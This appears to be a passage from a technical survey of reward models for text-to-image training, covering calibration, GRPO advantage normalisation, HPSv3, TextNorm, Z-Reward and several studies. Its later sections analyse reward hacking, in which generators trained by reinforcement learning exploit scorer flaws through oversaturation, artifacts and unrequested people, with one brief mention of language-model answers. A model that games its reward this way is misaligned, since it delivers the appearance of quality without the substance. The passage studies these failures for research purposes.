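DanceGRPO leads ReFL by a small margin and DDPO by a larger one, though Xue and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. They also report that DDPO's objective always diverged when they applied it to flow models, and they describe DDPO and DPOK as unstable on sets of more than about 100 prompts. The second claim seems too strong, since Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts and Fan and colleagues on 183. Reward backpropagation also has instabilities, including the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues observed.

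The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning is that it allows a wider choice of scorers, because it needs only the value of the score. Xue and colleagues could train on a pass-or-fail reward, which was 1 for images with an HPS score above 0.28 and 0 for the rest. Ban and colleagues' rewards include the share of checklist questions that a 27-billion-parameter VLM answers with "yes".

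## Whether the size of a score can be trusted

A scorer ranks well if it gives the better of two images the higher score. It is calibrated if the size of its output matches human judgments. When it predicts an 80% chance that people prefer an image, they should prefer it about 80% of the time, and images it rates 4 out of 5 should get about 4 from human raters. Best-of-$n$ selection needs only a good ranking, but the size of the score matters when a developer keeps every image above a fixed cut-off, weights training images by score, adds several scores together or trains on the score's gradient.

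### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so any amount $g(c)$ that depends on the prompt alone cancels:

$$\big[r(x_w,c) + g(c)\big] - \big[r(x_l,c) + g(c)\big] = r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c).$$

A scorer could add 5 points to every image of "a red apple" and subtract 5 from every image of "seven forks" and still fit the human choices equally well, because each choice compares images for the same prompt and the offset cancels. CrossPairs, from Su and colleagues, rely on the same cancellation with the roles of prompt and image swapped. The problem affects most preference scorers. The supplement to *HPSv3* shows that the losses behind PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all reduce to the same formula. The offsets depend on the network's design and starting weights because the human choices don't constrain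 them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an additional calibration step wherever a system needs to use a single score as a probability.

Many training methods are unaffected by these offsets. GRPO, for example, removes them by subtracting the mean score of each prompt's group. *Read It Back* (2026) relies on this to simplify its reward, which is the log-probability that a pretrained VLM assigns to the prompt's words given the image. Unusual wording lowers this reward for every image, but the paper doesn't correct for that because the correction would be the same for the whole group and would cancel. A fixed cut-off doesn't remove the offsets, so Xue and colleagues' pass mark of 0.28 on HPS may be easy to reach for one prompt and nearly impossible for another, for reasons unrelated to image quality.

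The scorer can also always lower its loss by raising the preferred image's score further above the other's. When the difference is $d$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.31 at $d = 1$, 0.13 at $d = 2$ and 0.018 at $d = 4$, and never reaches zero.

Disagreement between people limits this. If 70% of voters prefer one image and the data include all their votes, the expected loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d),$$

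which is lowest at $d = \log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. At that difference the model predicts exactly 70%. With enough conflicting votes, the Bradley–Terry loss therefore teaches calibration, but developers often remove the conflicts when they clean their data. For HPSv3, between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and its developers trained only on those pairs where confidence in the answer exceeded 95%. Close calls are the cases where a scorer most needs to learn a small margin, and this filter discards them.

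### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers group image pairs by the scorer's predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring image, then compare each group's average prediction with how often people did prefer it. The table below illustrates this with invented data for 1,000 pairs, 200 in each row.

| Range of predictions | Average prediction | Observed preference rate | Gap |
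|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 60–70% | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| 70–80% | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 80–90% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 81% | 14 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in each of the $B$ groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_b - \text{observed rate}_b\big| .$$

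Here it is 10.2 points. The invented scorer is overconfident, but its higher scores do go with stronger preferences. Halving all its scores would bring the average prediction in each row to within about a point of the observed rate. Preference accuracy can't reveal this kind of error, because halving the scores wouldn't change any ranking and accuracy would stay at 64.8%.

A low ECE doesn't prove that a scorer is useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. In the illustration, that would mean predicting 64.8% for every pair, whether the choice is obvious or close. This constant prediction would have a worse Brier score than the scorer with halved scores (0.228 compared with about 0.217). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower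 is better. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair in both orders, with opposite labels, so that the result doesn't depend on which item comes first.

Results from reward models for written answers give some idea of how large calibration errors can be. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7 points for a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter language model with 69.6% accuracy. The paper's own scorers, which predict a probability for each possible rating, had ECEs of 10.6 points at 81.0% accuracy and 5.2 points at 90.9%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) also found that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, with exceptions. For images, the main tests of HPSv3, TextNorm and Z-Reward measure accuracy or correlation instead of ECE, although all three address the size of the score.

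### How normalisation turns noise into signal

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it discards the size of the differences between scores. Two groups of four images can therefore produce identical advantages:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

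If the scorer's random error is about 0.002 per image, the order in the top row is largely due to chance and the order in the bottom row is almost certainly right, but training gives both the same weight.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. (Four of them also worked on UnifiedReward.) They argue that the update grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. That is true only if the deviations from the mean stay fixed while $\sigma$ shrinks. In a real group the two shrink together, so a tightly clustered group gets an update of the same size as a widely spread one, when it should get a smaller one.

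*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and gives examples in which CLIP and HPS-v2.1 scores barely differ between images for the same prompt. Whether such small differences are noise depends on how they compare with the scorer's errors, which can be tested, for example, by checking how often people agree with its ranking of nearly tied images. A narrow range alone doesn't prove that they are noise, since multiplying every score by 100 would widen the range without making the scorer any better.

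#### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A VLM judge compares every pair of images in a group of $G$, and the reward for image $i$ is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

The method then normalises these win rates in the same way as ordinary rewards. Wang and colleagues say that the wider range of win rates reduces the amplification. But if the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again become ±1.34 and ±0.45. A ranking of four nearly identical images therefore still has as much influence as a ranking of four very different ones.

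Win rates limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, while the winner of a strict ranking gets 1.53. Using win rates therefore weakens the reinforcement of an image whose extreme score comes from a flaw in the scorer. A judge that compares two images side by side may also be more accurate than one that scores them separately.

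Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards. They tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks one to five details per image.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
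| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

The third and fourth rows use the same scorer, so comparing them isolates the effect of win rates. Converting the scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. Their sample images partly support this, since the conversion alone reduced a drift towards dark pictures, but most of the benchmark gain came from the different judge. Gemini's checks are a reasonable but imperfect measure, matching the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 test items.

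Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random during training, which lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9. This suggests that training can tolerate some random mistakes, but a judge that consistently preferred darker images would bias the win rates toward them. The extra comparisons raised the time to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen.

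#### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Ban and colleagues address the amplification more directly. After putting their rewards on a common scale, they subtract the mean of each prompt's group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch consisted of the two groups of four above, its standard deviation would be about 0.081, and the advantages would be ±0.019 and ±0.006 for the tightly clustered group and ±1.86 and ±0.62 for the other. Prompt-dependent offsets can still inflate the batch's standard deviation, but this shrinks all the advantages by the same factor, much like a lower learning rate. The approach assumes that a given difference in score means about the same for every prompt, so it depends more on calibration than win rates do.

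### HPSv3: a score with a margin of error

HPSv3 represents uncertainty inside the scorer. Its network outputs two numbers for an image, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution with these values. The predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all possible draws:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2 .$$

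The loss is otherwise unchanged. Suppose the means differ by 2. With no uncertainty, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring image 88% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to about 73%. If the label then favors the lower-scoring image, the loss is about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so one surprising label has less effect on the scorer. For pairs with consistent labels, the loss still falls as the means move apart or the standard deviations shrink.

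The developers compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same backbone. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageReward's, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own, and from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPSv2's. The largest gain was on Pick-a-Pic, which fits the method's purpose, because each choice there was made by a single user and noisy labels are most likely. But that test set has only 500 pairs, so a gain of 2.2 points amounts to 11 pairs.

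These results don't show whether the predicted standard deviations match real disagreement between people. The means on their own are not calibrated as Bradley–Terry scores. HPSv3 gives images from the generator Kolors an average of 10.55 and images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average of −0.24. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, using only the means, this difference of 10.8 implies that people would choose the Stable Diffusion image about once in 49,000 comparisons. Including the predicted standard deviations would make that estimate less extreme, but a developer who uses only the mean as a reward ignores them.

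(HPSv3's paper gives its backbone as Qwen2-VL-7B, whereas Su and colleagues measured its loss of visual understanding against the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so part of that loss may come from the difference between the two backbones.)

### TextNorm: comparing a prompt with its alternatives

TextNorm takes an existing scorer and checks whether it prefers the real prompt to similar but wrong ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, have a language model or a simple rule write the alternatives $c_1,\dots,c_m$. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "two cats". The new score is

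$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,c) = \frac{e^{r(x,c)/T}}{e^{r(x,c)/T} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x,c_j)/T}} .$$

Lee and colleagues use the same kind of formula to train a scorer, while TextNorm applies it to one that is already trained. Suppose an image scores 0.9 for "two dogs", 0.8 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "two cats". With $T = 0.2$, its normalised score for "two dogs" is 0.61. Another image scores 0.8 for "two dogs" but 0.3 and 0.1 for the alternatives, so its normalised score is 0.90. Normalising reverses the order of the two images because the first scores almost as high for "three dogs" as for "two dogs".

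As in CrossPairs, any part of the score that depends only on the image cancels, but the prompt-dependent offsets remain because the formula compares scores for different prompts. An alternative prompt with a large positive offset could dominate the sum even if it describes the image badly. The result lies between 0 and 1 but isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators labelled the images as matching the prompt or not. The test measured how often a matching image scored higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. The full method combines ImageReward and PickScore.

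| Prompts | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counts | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of alternative prompts. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone reached 0.764. Normalising it over random prompts lowered this to 0.641, while normalising it over alternatives from a language model raised it to 0.780. Adding the second scorer raised it to 0.822, so most of the gain appeared only when the two scorers were combined. Kim and colleagues don't report the combination without normalisation, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on TextNorm. They also lightly tuned two settings on the benchmark itself, the temperature and the weight of a penalty for disagreement between the scorers.

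#### Tests under stronger optimisation

Kim and colleagues tested whether the normalised score works better as an optimisation target by using it for best-of-$n$ selection with up to 256 images, reward-weighted fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with DDPO. In their best-of-$n$ examples, the images selected using BLIP-2 got worse as $n$ grew, and some selected using the other ordinary scorers showed partly hidden or less realistic objects.

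Annotators compared 60 sets of images covering 30 prompts for the two kinds of training. After reward-weighted fine-tuning, the TextNorm generator won about twice as often as it lost on alignment, with similar or slightly better image quality. After reinforcement learning, its lead on alignment was larger, but image quality was somewhat lower than with the other rewards. Kim and colleagues suspect this was because their annotators had mainly judged alignment. Another possible explanation is that the formula cancels the part of the score that depends only on the image, so the generator has little reason to keep its pictures attractive.

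### Z-Reward: learning ratings as well as rankings

The most direct way to fix the scale of a score is to train on ratings. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) presents a scorer that predicts a probability for every possible rating. Annotators rate images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on text-image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each of the five main levels has 15 to 20 example images per criterion. After rating the images separately, annotators compare those with the same prompt and level, and move them up or down half a point where they see a difference.

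A scorer can't easily work the same way, because the example images alone would take about 307,000 tokens and, in use, the scorer is given only one image at a time. Jin and colleagues therefore train a large VLM, the teacher, to reason about an image before rating it, and then train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce the teacher's ratings without the reasoning.

#### Rating and gap losses

After writing its reasoning, the teacher assigns a probability $q(s)$ to each rating $s$, and its score is the average rating:

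$$\mu = \sum_s s\,q(s).$$

A scorer can average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If a rating of 4 has a probability of 0.8 and a rating of 3 has a probability of 0.2, the score is 3.8. If the remaining 0.2 is on 5 instead, the score is 4.2. A scorer that outputs only its most likely rating would give both images a 4.

Each training example contains two images for one prompt, with human ratings $s^*_w$ and $s^*_l$. The teacher writes several responses for each image. One loss raises the probability of the human rating, and another makes the difference between the two scores match the difference between the human ratings:

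$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = -\log q(s^*), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\big|(\mu_w - \mu_l) - (s^*_w - s^*_l)\big|}{4},$$

averaged over the responses. The 4 is the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. GRPO also trains the teacher's reasoning, with rewards that are higher when a response's score is close to the human rating and its gap is close to the human gap. The total loss is a weighted sum of the GRPO term and the two direct losses.

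The gap loss removes the incentive to keep widening the margin between two scores. Suppose people rate two images 4.5 and 3.5, and the teacher gives them 4.2 and 2.9. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.24, and the gap loss is 0.075. If the teacher's lower score drops to 1.0, the Bradley–Terry loss would fall to 0.04, but the gap loss rises to 0.55. The rating loss also rules out arbitrary offsets, because adding a point to every image for one prompt would move its scores away from the human ratings.

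The teacher's predicted distribution of ratings is less well supported by evidence than its average. Each training image normally has one final rating, and the rating loss is lowest when the teacher assigns all the probability to that rating. The teacher can therefore learn uncertainty only indirectly, from similar images with different ratings. Jin and colleagues collected several ratings per image for their test set but don't compare the predicted spread with the annotators' disagreement.

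#### Distillation and results

The student matches the teacher's distribution $q_T$ by minimising the KL divergence from it to the student's own distribution $q_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_T(s \mid x,c,\text{reasoning})\,\|\,q_\phi(s \mid x,c)\big).$$

It needs one output token per rating, compared with about 750 for a model that writes its reasoning. The teacher has 27 billion parameters and the student 9 billion.

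The table compares the 9-billion-parameter models and the teacher on an internal test set. Linear correlation measures how closely scores and human ratings follow a straight line.

| Scorer | Preference accuracy | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, untrained | 0.656 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| 9B, trained on ratings only | 0.746 | 0.530 | 0.494 |
| 9B, RewardDance | 0.782 | 0.518 | 0.434 |
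| 9B, teacher's method | 0.840 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| 9B, Z-Reward student | 0.886 | 0.739 | 0.688 |
| 27B, Z-Reward teacher | 0.896 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

RewardDance is an earlier method that Jin and colleagues reproduced as a baseline, using explanations that another model wrote after the fact. Compared with training on ratings only, it raised preference accuracy from 0.746 to 0.782 but lowered the linear correlation from 0.530 to 0.518 and the rank correlation from 0.494 to 0.434. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick RewardDance, even though its scores follow the human ratings less closely. Score offsets that vary by prompt could cause this pattern, because they distort correlations across prompts without affecting comparisons within a prompt. The 27-billion-parameter version of RewardDance improved on all three measures, so the drop in correlation isn't inherent in the method.

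Jin and colleagues measure calibration by the correlations, which is too generous because a scorer that rated every image exactly one point too high would still have a perfect linear correlation. The average distance between predicted and human ratings would reveal this error. The test images also come from the same annotation process as the training data, which favours scorers that have learned its rubric.

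The distillation result is more robust. The student, which learned to copy the teacher's final judgement, did much better than the same small model trained with the teacher's own method. It also did better than a model that learned to imitate the teacher's reasoning token by token (0.831 accuracy).

#### The tuned generator

Jin and colleagues then trained an image generator on the student's gradient, using a version of ReFL that also reaches earlier denoising steps. They combined the scores for all four criteria, so a criterion with an inflated scale would dominate the others. A shared rubric makes that less likely.

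Professional annotators compared the tuned generator with the original on 400 held-out prompts, without knowing which was which. The net preference for the tuned generator was 41.3%, calculated as

$$\frac{\text{better} - \text{worse}}{\text{better} + \text{same} + \text{worse}} .$$

This figure would result if annotators preferred the tuned generator for 60% of prompts and the original for 18.7%, with the rest tied. It would also result if there were no ties and they preferred the tuned generator in about 71% of comparisons, so it isn't a win rate.

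This is strong evidence that Z-Reward can improve a generator, but not that calibration is the reason. Jin and colleagues compared the trained generator only with the generator before this training. Training a second generator in the same way, but against a Bradley–Terry scorer of similar accuracy, would test whether the rating and gap losses make a difference.

### Whether calibration survives training

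A scorer's calibration depends on the images it scores, and training the generator changes those images. In theory, calibration can still stay the same. For a given prompt, both best-of-$n$ selection and the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiply each image's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so images with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities. If 80% of the images with a certain score matched the prompt before optimisation, 80% of those with that score still match it afterwards.

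Real training departs from this ideal because updating a generator's weights changes which images it makes at each score. The generator may reach a high score through a texture or style that was rare in the calibration data. Strong selection is a problem even when the weights stay fixed, because it relies on scores that were rare before selection. In best-of-64, half of the selected images come from the top 1.1% of the generator's output. A calibration test on 1,000 unselected images would include only about 11 from that range, too few to check calibration there.

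Scorers can lose accuracy quickly on unfamiliar images. In an experiment from *HPSv3*, the HPSv3 network trained only on HPSv2's dataset reached 82.3% accuracy on that dataset's test pairs but 66.6% on the newer HPSv3 test set. With the full training data, the same network scored 85.4% and 76.9%. The newer pairs are evidently harder, but accuracy on them rose by about ten points once the training data covered similar images. The same kind of mismatch between training data and scored images can arise when a generator changes during optimisation.

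High scores have clearly stopped being reliable in some cases. In Wang and colleagues' run against HPSv2, the score kept rising after the images had collapsed into heavy oversaturation at around step 160. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised against HPSv3 that scores highly but breaks specific requirements of its prompt. Hong and colleagues found a blind spot shared by rewards for aesthetics, human preference and alignment.

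Z-Reward's human comparison shows that higher scores still meant better images after training, at least on average. It doesn't show whether an image with a predicted rating of 4.5 would still get 4.5 from annotators. To find out, developers could have people rate images from several points during training and compare those ratings with the predictions. For predicted preferences, they could rebuild the calibration table at each point. A five-row table with 200 pairs per row would need roughly 1,000 new judgements each time, and an observed rate of 70% in one row would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

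## What generators learn to exploit

Picking the highest-scoring image favours images that the scorer overrates, even if its errors are purely random. To see how large the effect is, suppose that an image's score $S$ is its true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is unrelated to the quality. On average, quality then accounts for half of any score:

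$$S = Q + E, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S .$$

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest score among 100 images averages about 3.5. The top-scoring image's true quality averages only about 1.8, and the rest of its score is scoring error. A perfect scorer would pick an image whose quality averages 2.5.

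This imaginary scorer would rank 75% of pairs correctly, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench 2. At 60% accuracy, which HPSv3 and UnifiedReward reach on that benchmark, the scorer's errors would be about three times as large as the variation in quality, and the image it scored highest out of 100 would have an average quality of only 0.8.

More selection still improves quality in this model. With the first scorer, the highest-scoring of 10,000 images has an average score of 5.4 and an average quality of 2.7. The score rises more than quality does, but quality never falls, so errors of this kind can't explain why some generators get worse during training.

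### Rare but very large errors

Suppose that one image in a hundred also has a flaw that adds 10 to its score without affecting its quality. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises the average top score from about 2.9 to 7.9, but lowers the average quality of the selected image from 0.98 to 0.77. With 100 samples, at least one has the flaw 63% of the time, and when one does, a flawed image is nearly always selected. Choosing from 1,000 images would raise quality again, because about ten would have the flaw and, since it adds the same amount to each score, quality would partly decide which of the ten is selected.

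When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows, so larger samples continue to contain much larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty may then fail to help, because some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in true quality.

Suppose, for example, that the scorer overrates one image in a million by 1,000 points. A generator that produces such images 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, while its KL divergence from the starting generator is only about 0.08. The other 99% of its images are unchanged, so average quality hardly changes. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an image's rarity, and heavy-tailed errors grow faster. The same paper proves that optimisation under a KL penalty does improve quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent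 of quality.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to image scorers with a maximum value, such as CLIPScore and VQAScore, because their errors can't grow without limit. But the example of the flaw shows that errors of a fixed size can also make selection counterproductive over the range of sample sizes developers use.

### Errors that training can find

Both models so far treat errors as luck. In practice a scorer's errors depend on visible features, and training can make those features more common. Let $f$ be the colour saturation of an image and $q$ everything else that people value. Suppose that strong saturation spoils an image but the scorer always rewards more of it:

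$$\text{true quality} = q - 0.1 f^2, \qquad \text{score} = q + f .$$

If $q$ and $f$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. The score rises by $2/\beta$, while true quality changes by $1/\beta - 0.1/\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the score is up by 10 and quality is up by 2.5, its largest possible gain. At $\beta = 0.1$, the score is up by 20 but quality is back at its starting level, and with weaker penalties it falls below that level.

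*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in a generator trained on CLIP scores alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and two measures of appeal, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

One proposed cause of reward exploitation is a loss that sets the same target score $C$ for every prompt and subtracts the weighted rewards from it. That explanation is doubtful as stated, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. More plausibly, this loss keeps rewarding higher scores even on prompts where the images are already as good as the generator can make them.

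Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a reward model scores outputs unlike its training data, the scores depend mostly on superficial features that usually accompany quality, such as the length of a language model's answer.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) define a proxy reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it is worse, by the true measure, than the starting generator. The saturation example meets this definition, even though moderate training against the same score would improve the generator. Knowing that a scorer is hackable therefore doesn't tell a developer how far they can safely optimise against it.

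### One generator under four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on four different rewards to compare the side effects. Janus-Pro-1B produces images as tokens, and training lasted about 3,000 steps. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Visible change |
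|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, LAION aesthetic score | Object accuracy, match with the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less variety |
| ORM | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects, less variety |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately | No clear decline | Colours still oversaturated |

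PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. Training on HPS alone was the least stable, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the combination was steadier, but most of the progress came from HPS, which explains the saturated colours.

All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues built a score for the absence of artifacts, and it showed no meaningful increase under any of the rewards. So training failed to remove the artifacts, but it may not have added many. Hong and colleagues make a stronger claim than this supports, describing the artifacts as a way for the generator to exploit a blind spot in every reward.

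#### The test on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test the blind spot directly. Each pair has a clean image and one with an artifact, both for the same prompt. A scorer gets one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
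| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor are significantly worse than guessing, which means they tend to reward whatever accompanies the artifacts in these images.

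Unlike HPS, the detector and ORM have low accuracy because they give equal scores to more than 70% of the pairs. When their scores differ, they are right about three times out of four. These rewards would therefore usually give GRPO no signal about artifacts. With HPS, which never ties, GRPO would reinforce the faulty image almost as often as the clean one.

#### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

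$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} .$$

Hong and colleagues improved the question they ask the VLM instead of training the VLM. Starting from a one-line question, a program collects labelled images that the VLM misjudges, has a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that predict the labels best. The final question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. This took only about 200 labelled images. They don't say whether those images are separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high.

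They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings on the WISE benchmark, including results for the larger Janus-Pro-7B from Hong and colleagues' supplement.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
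| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism improved in every case. Consistency with the prompt improved much less. For the 1B model trained on HPS, for example, it rose from 0.296 to 0.300, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. On a second benchmark, adding ArtifactReward to the combined reward left the 7B model's total score almost unchanged (1.016 against 1.015).

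The results without ArtifactReward complicate the paper's account, because GPT-4o rated the 1B model as more realistic after training on any of the four rewards than before. The clearest case of reward hacking in these results is the 7B model trained on HPS. Its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416, while its aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653. A weak generator may have more room for real improvement before it starts to gain mainly from a scorer's mistakes.

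AI models did all the rating in these benchmarks, so people may not agree with the results. ArtifactReward is also an imperfect proxy. It made the wrong choice on 39 of the pairs, and a generator might score well on it by drawing scenes too simple to contain obvious faults.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards illustration

Most scorers take finished images as input. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiNa-LRM, which instead scores latents, the compressed representations that many generators work in before converting the result to pixels. Skipping this conversion saves memory, and a training step that used DiNa-LRM's gradient needed about half as much peak memory as one that used HPSv3's.

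DiNa-LRM builds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and learns from about 800,000 preference pairs in HPSv3's dataset. Training adds the same noise to both latents in a pair and assumes that the judgement becomes less certain as the noise increases. For noise level $t$, the predicted preference is

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid t, c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 0.2 gives a 92% preference for clean images but only 58% at $t = 0.5$. The scorer averaged 71.5% accuracy over four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3.

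Liu and colleagues tracked PickScore during training but didn't optimise for it. In a 150-step run with ReFL, PickScore rose together with the reward. In a longer run with a faster version of Flow-GRPO, PickScore rose at first and then stalled or declined. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It also tended to draw anime or illustrations when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic style.

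They attribute the people to the scorer's tendency to give higher scores to images with human subjects. They don't report how often either change occurred. It is also unclear whether scoring latents instead of pixels contributed. Latents may hide small pixel-level defects, but people and illustration styles are easy to detect in either form, so the preference data are a more likely source. Training the same generator against HPSv3 for the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations.

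### Loss of diversity

A generator can lose variety even if its scorer makes no mistakes. The expected reward is highest when the generator always produces the single highest-scoring image for a prompt, so only the KL penalty or a similar term preserves variety. He et al. illustrate this with a tiny diffusion model whose data form several clusters, some with high rewards. When they trained it using DDPO with a strong penalty, the reward barely rose. With a weak penalty, the model collapsed and missed some of the high-reward clusters.

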